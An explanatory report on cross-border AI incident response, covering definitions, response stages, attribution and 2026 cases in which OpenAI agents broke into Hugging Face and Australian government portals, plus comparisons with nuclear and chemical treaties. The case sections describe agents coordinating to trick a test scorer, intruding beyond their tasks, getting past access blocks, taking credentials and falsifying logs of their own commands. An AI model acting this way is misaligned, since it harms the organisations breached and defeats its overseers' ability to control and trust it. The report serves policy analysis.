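# International response to AI incidents: notification, investigation and disputed attribution

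## What an AI incident is and what responding to one involves

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. When the system comes from one country and the harm occurs in another, no single government has all the facts and powers it needs to respond. Governments then have to tell each other what happened, judge how serious it is, stop it, find the cause and settle who is responsible. States have built international arrangements for this work in nuclear safety, aviation and public health, but most of the equivalent arrangements for AI do not exist yet.

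### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point is a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew them up after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An incident in their sense is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

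- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition is broad. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. "Use" includes misuse, so a successful scam using a chatbot counts, as does a chatbot malfunction. A serious incident is one that involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, though Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. Their most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. A state that cannot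 cope alone needs help from other countries.

A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. A near miss is an event that almost caused serious harm and exposed a fault that could recur elsewhere. The OECD definitions class near misses as hazards because no harm occurred. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) instead count near misses as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system that becomes dangerous only on contact with the outside world. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" would therefore cover near misses under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends explicitly extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

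Definitions of an AI incident agree more on the core of the concept. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese and British researchers led jointly, defines the term almost as the OECD does, although China is not an OECD member.

American agencies have added a category of incident based on what the AI system did rather than the harm that followed. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator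 set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions.

These definitions can classify the same event differently. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which a model from the American company Anthropic was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Under the OECD's definitions this looks like a hazard, since it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed, but it also fits the agencies' description of a control incident fairly well.

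### Four kinds of cause

The first kind of cause is an accident, in which a system fails or people set it up carelessly, and nobody intended the result. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In a loss of control by the developer, the system oversteps limits that its developer or operator meant it to observe, as in the visa case. The line between the two is not sharp, since the deletion would look more like a loss of control if somebody had told the system to leave the code alone.

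Misuse by private actors occurs when criminals, extremists or others use a working system to cause harm. Wei and Heim's examples include a financial scam that took $25.6 million and the use of AI to help plan attacks with explosives. The last category is deliberate state action, in which a government or people working for it use AI against another country. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria for international escalation on ten cases, including an AI-assisted espionage operation by state-sponsored hackers and a cluster of influence campaigns with funding from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

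These causes call for different responses. An accident needs a technical fix and perhaps compensation, a crime needs police, and a hostile act by a state may bring a diplomatic protest or worse. But at the start, the victim often knows least about the cause. A government that finds an AI agent in its networks may not know whether foreign spies sent it, criminals rented it, or a laboratory lost control of it during a test. A state whose laboratory did lose control of an agent might struggle to convince anybody, because a state that sent one deliberately would also have good reason to call it an accident.

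### Why incidents cross borders

A company in one country can train a model and run it on computers in a second, and a customer in a third can use it to defraud somebody in a fourth. Companies routinely sell access to AI over the internet and rent computing power wherever it suits them. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed by heads of state and company executives and published by Government.nl, describes the most advanced models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that no country could contain the risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

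This spread divides both the evidence and the power to act. The developer may hold records of what the model did. The country that hosts the hardware can order the hardware's owner to preserve data or disconnect a machine. Police in the user's country can question the user, while the victim's government sees the damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model give dangerous help but not see what happens afterwards, because the harm occurs outside its systems. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may not even see the model give the help.

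Information about an incident does not automatically pass from the developer's country to the victim's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after an agent from the American company OpenAI breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to notify the Australian government, and sent the notice to a general public inbox.

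### The stages of response

A full response to an incident of this kind runs through seven stages:

1. Detection: someone notices that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it.
2. Notification: the government that knows of the incident tells other governments or an international body.
3. Triage: officials judge how serious the incident is and whether it needs an international response.
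4. Containment: whoever controls the system, the hardware or the affected network stops the incident from continuing or spreading.
5. Investigation: investigators secure the evidence and work out what happened and why.
6. Attribution: those with the evidence and the authority establish who is responsible.
7. Follow-up: companies and governments repair the fault, settle any claims and pass on the lessons to others who could suffer the same failure.

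Real cases do not follow this order. A company that finds its agent in someone else's network will usually try to stop it before notifying anyone, which is sensible. But investigating before notifying causes problems, because a foreign government cannot check its own systems or preserve its own evidence until it hears of the incident. Fischer and Presta report that in the Medicare case, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal inquiry.

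The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA divides a company's work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Contact with affected parties and government falls under reporting, although the agencies want companies to apply the practices throughout. This order suits an organisation managing its own systems, but states have to notify each other much earlier because most of the other stages depend on notification.

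### Technical, legal and political attribution

Attribution can be technical, legal or political, and governments that argue about it sometimes mean different things. Technical attribution establishes from evidence which system and which operator caused an incident. For example, investigators might trace an intrusion to an agent running under a particular company's account. Legal attribution establishes that conduct counts as the act of a state under international law, which can include the conduct of private actors if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Political attribution is a government's decision to name, publicly or privately, whom it holds responsible.

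The distinction comes from disputes over computer attacks. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written by legal scholars in the Sino-European Expert Working Group, stresses that only legal attribution can establish an internationally wrongful act, meaning a breach of a state's obligations under international law. A government may be sure on technical grounds who was responsible but keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources or a trade negotiation. It may also publicly accuse another state on evidence that would not satisfy a lawyer. The paper recommends that states avoid public attributions without sufficient support, though the Chinese and European sides differ on how strict the evidence standard should be.

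Autonomous agents also make legal responsibility harder to assign. The main US statute against computer intrusion requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clear responsible party to whom such a rule applies. Investigators can then identify the model and the test in which it was running without establishing who is responsible for the damage.

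### Who responds, and what exists in December 2026

A company's own team usually acts first. It has the records and can shut the system down, but it also has a stake in what the inquiry finds. A national agency such as CISA works under one country's law and answers to one government, so other states may distrust its account when that country's company or military is accused. The AI Office of the European Union applies a single law across the member states, but it would still be an outsider in a dispute between, say, the United States and China. An intergovernmental body is an organisation that states create by agreement, with the powers they choose to give it. An incident response body would be a standing organisation of this kind that receives notices of incidents, assesses them, coordinates help and may investigate.

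No such body appears to exist for AI as of early December 2026. The closest in form is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports broad aims, including that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no role in handling incidents.

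Databases are the oldest working part of AI incident response. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from news reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The AI Incident Database, which is privately run, relies on submissions from the public. Wei and Heim find that such independent databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from a failure. A database that depends on the press also cannot give early warning, because it records an incident only after journalists have learned of it.

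Legal duties to report are newer and patchier. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California has a reporting law, and Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027, with deadlines that differ from California's. They find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its limits. A White House task force has, however, told developers to disclose incidents at once, and Hoefer writes that it is having a disclosure process designed. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023. Under all these duties, companies report to authorities at home or in the EU, which does not by itself inform a victim's government elsewhere. In the World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries, fewer than 30 per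 cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Computer emergency teams, which handle network intrusions and exchange warnings with foreign counterparts, have started to prepare for AI incidents. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in which CISA and private companies rehearsed their response to an attack involving an AI system. Much remains unsettled even within one country. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

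Less is in place between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but each side's announcement gave it only one sentence, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses across borders, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) gives no timetable. On a joint body, the nine states and nine companies that signed the Paris text on 9 November said only that they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help",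 according to the wording on Government.nl.

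## Two incidents of 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and the Australian Medicare portal

Two incidents in mid-2026 tested most of these stages. In both, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing runs got into another organization's computers without being told to. The victims were the company Hugging Face and the Australian government. By the government's account, the Australian breach did little damage, but the public did not hear of it for more than three months.

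### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could see their full hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw did not offer a way in.

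Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research later studied the agents' records on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. The entries up to 12 July follow their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

- **8 July:** OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents, which it intends to keep isolated from one another. By the evening some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, are exchanging messages.
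- **9 July:** The agents divide up work on a common project, which is to trick the automated scorer into giving them a pass.
- **10 July:** Some agents start trying to get into Hugging Face, where they hope to find clues about how the scorer works.
- **11 July:** Hundreds of agents drop other work and join in. By the afternoon they are running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
- **12 July:** Many of the agents' runs end, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack winds down.
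- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system of unknown origin.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says that its models were responsible.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with each other and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway, largely because it might help the other agents. The incident closely fits the American agencies' definition of a control incident.

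This would have been hard to guess from Hugging Face's side alone. Hundreds of coordinated attackers working over several days would normally suggest a state or a large criminal group, and few investigators would suspect that the motive was to learn how a test is graded. Hugging Face carried out its own forensics, though it had some trouble with the commercial AI models it tried to use. It could tell that an AI system was behind the intrusion, but not whose. OpenAI had the transcripts that could answer that question.

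Even those transcripts were imperfect evidence. Many agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and some succeeded. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The falsification was small in scale, and in the cases they saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But a company could still, in good faith, hand over logs containing false entries.

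OpenAI's statement came ten days after the height of the attack and five days after Hugging Face had gone public. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" those five days to confirm the incident. If OpenAI already knew on 16 July that the agents were its own, it needed to be under a duty to tell the victim at once. If it did not know, Hugging Face needed a way to ask all the large developers to check their records for matching activity. Neither the duty nor a procedure for such requests appears to have existed.

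### The Medicare portal, June to October 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched earlier training and test runs for other victims. In August it found that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The site produces tables of health spending and drug subsidies, mostly for researchers.

The agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products.

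In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to date the main events up to 19 September, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- **19 June, between 4 and 5 am:** After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turns to the Medicare portal and gets in.
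- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **14 September:** After a weekend, staff begin to check whether the flaw that OpenAI described is real. The agency's head of cybersecurity gives other technology executives a first warning.
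- **15 September:** The security team confirms the flaw.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September:** Officials hold a technical briefing with OpenAI.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who is in New York for the UN General Assembly, makes the breach public after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
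- **29 September:** OpenAI apologises.
- **6 October:** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

Other accounts give different dates for the breach itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 June, which is the same moment in American time. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 18 July, probably in error, since OpenAI and the tabled emails both place the breach in June.

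### What the agent read and wrote

Albanese said the agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files after getting around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests, and had written files to an internal server. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the government as saying that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said it had reached infrastructure behind the public site. The government also said the agent had accessed no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the material as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

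OpenAI has given two accounts, which differ on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its email of 10 September, the company wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said in a public statement that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, and had run commands and written files. In both accounts, OpenAI says that the model did not reach individual patients' records.

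OpenAI delayed disclosure for four weeks so that it could give a full account, but its first account missed the stolen credentials. A security team would want to know about these before almost anything else, because whoever holds them may be able to get back in.

Some specialists doubted at first that there had been a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived copies of the site directed visitors to a section that required no login. On this reading, the files that the agent "wrote" may have been chart images that the portal created whenever anyone requested one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense". At that point neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

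The doubters were probably right that the data had little protection. Marles conceded that its security was not particularly strong, and Kwon later called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The doubters' innocent explanation of what the agent did looks weaker now. Within days OpenAI said that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials, and a company has little reason to admit that falsely.

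*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was investigating on 24 September. No forensic findings from the directorate appear to be public as of early December. Services Australia independently confirmed that the flaw existed, but this does not establish what the agent did with it. Gallagher said that the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. The broad agreement between the government and OpenAI is therefore weaker corroboration than it seems, because both accounts depend heavily on OpenAI's records.

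### Other systems

OpenAI's statement, as Gibson reproduces it, covers three more Australian bodies:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and received configuration data, operational logs and website metadata. It did not access individuals' crime records.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
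- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls and failed.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts the total at five or more federal and state websites, including the Medicare portal.

The Institute of Health and Welfare case shows why the reporting threshold matters. OpenAI applied its own criterion for disclosure and, as Smalley and Greig report, said the incident did not meet it because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may be fair for the downloads, but the failed attempts to get past access controls look more like a near miss. Australia would have no right to hear of those attempts under a rule that covers only completed harm.

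Agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from their trainers. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, linked attempts in May and June against the University of New Mexico's digital library and the statistics site Data USA to swarms of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

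By 6 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions. It was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for such incidents, using AI models to read through about 50 petabytes of records. Victims could not do this search themselves because the records belong to the company. Anthropic revealed in July that its own agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name. It told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

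### Where the time went

The agent broke into the Medicare portal 97 days before the Australian public learned of it. For the first 54 of those days, apparently nobody knew. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. In June, then, there was no such live monitoring of agents in training and testing, and no duty on the developer to carry it out. Better detection at Services Australia would also have helped, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why the country's security agencies had missed the breach.

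The next 29 days, from OpenAI's internal record to its email, are the hardest to excuse. Kwon repeated at the hearing that the company should not have waited for the full facts. There was no deadline for a preliminary notice. If the deadline ran from when a company discovered an incident, and the company could correct its first report later, it would not need to wait for a complete account. The change in OpenAI's story about credentials suggests that corrections will be necessary however long a company waits.

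The email then sat unread for about a day and a half because there was no proper point of contact. Services Australia had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese blamed the company for choosing that address, and a company of OpenAI's size could surely have found someone to phone. Still, an agreed contact for AI developers would have removed the choice, and this is probably the easiest of the gaps to close.

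Confirming the flaw took until 15 September, with a weekend in between. Some checking is unavoidable when an unexpected email reports a flaw in a government system. But OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the technical briefing that gave the government confidence in its understanding came 12 days later. An agreed procedure for sending evidence with the first notice and verifying the sender's identity would have shortened the delay.

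Canberra also lacked escalation criteria that suited the case, which largely explains why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it as one. A vulnerability report calls for a repair, but a foreign company's agent breaking into a government system on its own initiative also raises legal and diplomatic questions, and the procedure did not tell technical staff to pass those upwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* largely agrees. It finds that Australia's procedures work well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed for novel incidents of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

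Albanese did not speak publicly for another five days. This short delay is easier to defend than the earlier ones, because the government was still finding out what had happened. But the government and OpenAI had not agreed on who would publish what, or when, so either could have surprised the other. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

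### Australia's response

Services Australia closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The government set up a taskforce, ordered the rapid review and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Albanese complained directly to Altman about the late notice.

PM&C describes OpenAI as constructive after its first contact, but finds the timing and method of that contact inadequate. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Such a requirement could cover cases like the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents tried and failed to get past controls. The review also calls for faster information sharing between technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

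The review also recommends ways to increase Australia's influence over companies that develop their models abroad. It proposes staff exchanges and technical placements with the leading AI companies, and suggests that the government encourage them to base research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". This is sensible for a country that can pass laws but does not hold the records, though smaller countries will have less to offer such companies.

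OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response taskforce, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, where models now work from stored copies of web pages. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, so for now Australia depends largely on companies reporting incidents voluntarily.

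## How dual-use technologies are governed across borders, and where AI differs

No treaty entitled Australia to information about OpenAI's agents. Such treaties exist for some older technologies because governments faced a similar problem with them decades ago. A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful purposes and harmful or military ones. States want the benefits and fear the harmful uses, but they often cannot tell which a rival is pursuing. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 per cent for power stations can also enrich it to 90 per cent for bombs. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it.

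States govern dual-use technologies through inspections of nuclear material, bans on chemical and biological weapons, and shared lists of goods that need an export licence. These arrangements differ a good deal in who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that have the technology agree to share it.

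The treaty's checks apply to material more than to knowledge. Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check these declarations against the actual stock. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a state would need for one bomb. If a state diverts that much material in a form close to weapons use, the agency aims to find out within about a month.

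IAEA safeguards work for declared nuclear sites, but they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it disclose more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places, where the inspectors can swab surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board reported Iran in early 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In North Korea's case, inspectors detected a problem in 1992, when its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but enforcement failed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003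 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because industry uses toxic chemicals in enormous quantities and the treaty could not simply restrict them. A toxic chemical or its precursor counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. A plastics factory can therefore legally hold phosgene that an army could not legally store for its shells. The definition also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

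Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals. The strictest covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The other two cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Companies report activities above set amounts to their government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW sends inspectors to check the figures. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, though none has.

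By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW verification. If a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend its rights and refer grave cases to the United Nations. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after OPCW investigators attributed chemical attacks to its air force.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no body to verify compliance. Members are supposed to file yearly returns on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not. A support unit of a few people in Geneva collects the returns without checking them. A state that suspects another of a violation can call a consultation or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia brought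 a complaint in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's role only in 1992. Other governments had suspected it from the start but had no right to inspect the site.

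States later tried to add inspections but failed. Politics was a major reason, but biology is also hard to inspect. A programme can start from a single vial, grow the organism when needed, and sterilise the equipment afterwards, so an inspector may find a working vaccine plant and no stock to count.

### Export control groups

Supplier countries also coordinate to keep sensitive goods from reaching the wrong buyers. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 covers rockets and drones, and is strictest on those that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 has the widest scope, covering conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including electronics and software.

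None of the groups is based on a treaty. Members agree on common lists, and each then decides on export licences under its own law. No international inspectors check these decisions. A company that ships without a licence may face prosecution at home, but a government that ignores the list faces little more than complaints from the other members. The groups work by consensus, so Russia, as a member of Wassenaar, can block changes to that group's list. China belongs to none of the three, which is a serious gap for any attempt to control AI this way.

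### What made control workable

Nuclear safeguards depend heavily on weapons material being scarce, few plants being able to make it, and the work leaving physical traces. These conditions hold less well for chemical weapons. They barely hold for biological weapons, which partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. How far they hold for AI depends on whether the thing to control is a training site, a closed model (one whose developer keeps its trained parameters, or weights, private) or an open-weight model.

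| Property | Nuclear material | Large AI training sites | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips from a few makers | Weights, while they stay secret | None, since anyone can copy the weights |
| Few facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes, for the largest sites | Data centres of the developer and its partners | No, any suitable computer will do |
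| Physical traces | Radiation, particles | Buildings, power use, cooling | Few, though the developer has digital logs | Few, mostly digital traces on victims' systems |

Large training sites are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear plants because they need many advanced chips and a supply of electricity that is hard to hide. An inspector could count the chips and measure the electricity use, but neither would show what the finished model can do, since training a medical model may take the same power as training a hacking agent. An AI incident also need not come from a large site, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

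The developer of a closed model can cut off a user, change the safeguards or withdraw the model, but this control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Theft of weights is harder to notice than theft of plutonium. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who finds every file in place still can't tell whether the model was copied. The closest thing to a physical trace is the developer's logs, and the Hugging Face case showed that agents can put false entries in them.

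Open-weight models fail all three tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the weights after release, and that users can retrain a model at little cost to remove its safeguards. Users may also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

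Özcan and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the lag is roughly this long, strict control of closed models provides some time before the same abilities become available to everyone. That delay is useful, but it is much shorter than the decades for which nuclear controls have held back most would-be proliferators. For released models, AI looks more like biology, where states mostly have to prepare for misuse they will not foresee.

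### The nuclear agency analogy

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was favourable to the idea. The best argument for the analogy is that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported creating the IAEA during the Cold War, despite deep mistrust. Its inspectors regularly enter sensitive sites and mostly keep what they see confidential. It also helps states with reactors, medicine and farming, which gives those without nuclear weapons a reason to belong. An AI agency could similarly offer access and expertise. It could also start small, as the IAEA did in 1957, when its powers were much weaker than they are now.

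An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have no equivalent of uranium to count. It would have to measure chips or computing power, which are only indirect signs of what a model can do. The nuclear bargain also left the five leading powers largely outside an inspection system that covered everybody else. Copying that for AI would exempt the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and so presumably much of the risk. An AI agency would also have to adapt faster. Forty years passed between the IAEA's founding and the Additional Protocol, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

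Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies on bodies from civil aviation to banking supervision, suggests asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution to copy. The functions it lists include monitoring and managing globally significant safety and security risks. It also notes that formal treaties were easier to conclude just after the Second World War than they are now, and expects a web of overlapping institutions for AI. Microsoft sells AI and might prefer a loose web to one strong agency. Still, asking about functions seems right for incident response, because one institution can do quite different jobs. At the IAEA, safeguards inspectors try to establish that no state is secretly diverting nuclear material, while other staff receive notices of nuclear accidents and arrange help.

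An incident response body for AI would mostly do the second job, dealing with events that somebody had already noticed. It could therefore be useful long before anyone worked out how to verify what happens inside a training site. The two jobs may even conflict, because a government might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to an agency that could use the report as evidence of a treaty breach. The IAEA runs them in separate departments, and an AI body would probably need at least that much separation.

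### The military exemption

Even states that accept inspection usually exclude military activity from it. Under the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, but the agency has no right to classified details. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, will need such an arrangement.

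International aviation law has a similar gap. The Chicago Convention of 1944 covers civil aircraft but not those in military, customs or police service, so its rules on accident investigation do not bind an air force that loses a plane. The EU's AI Act likewise does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defence.

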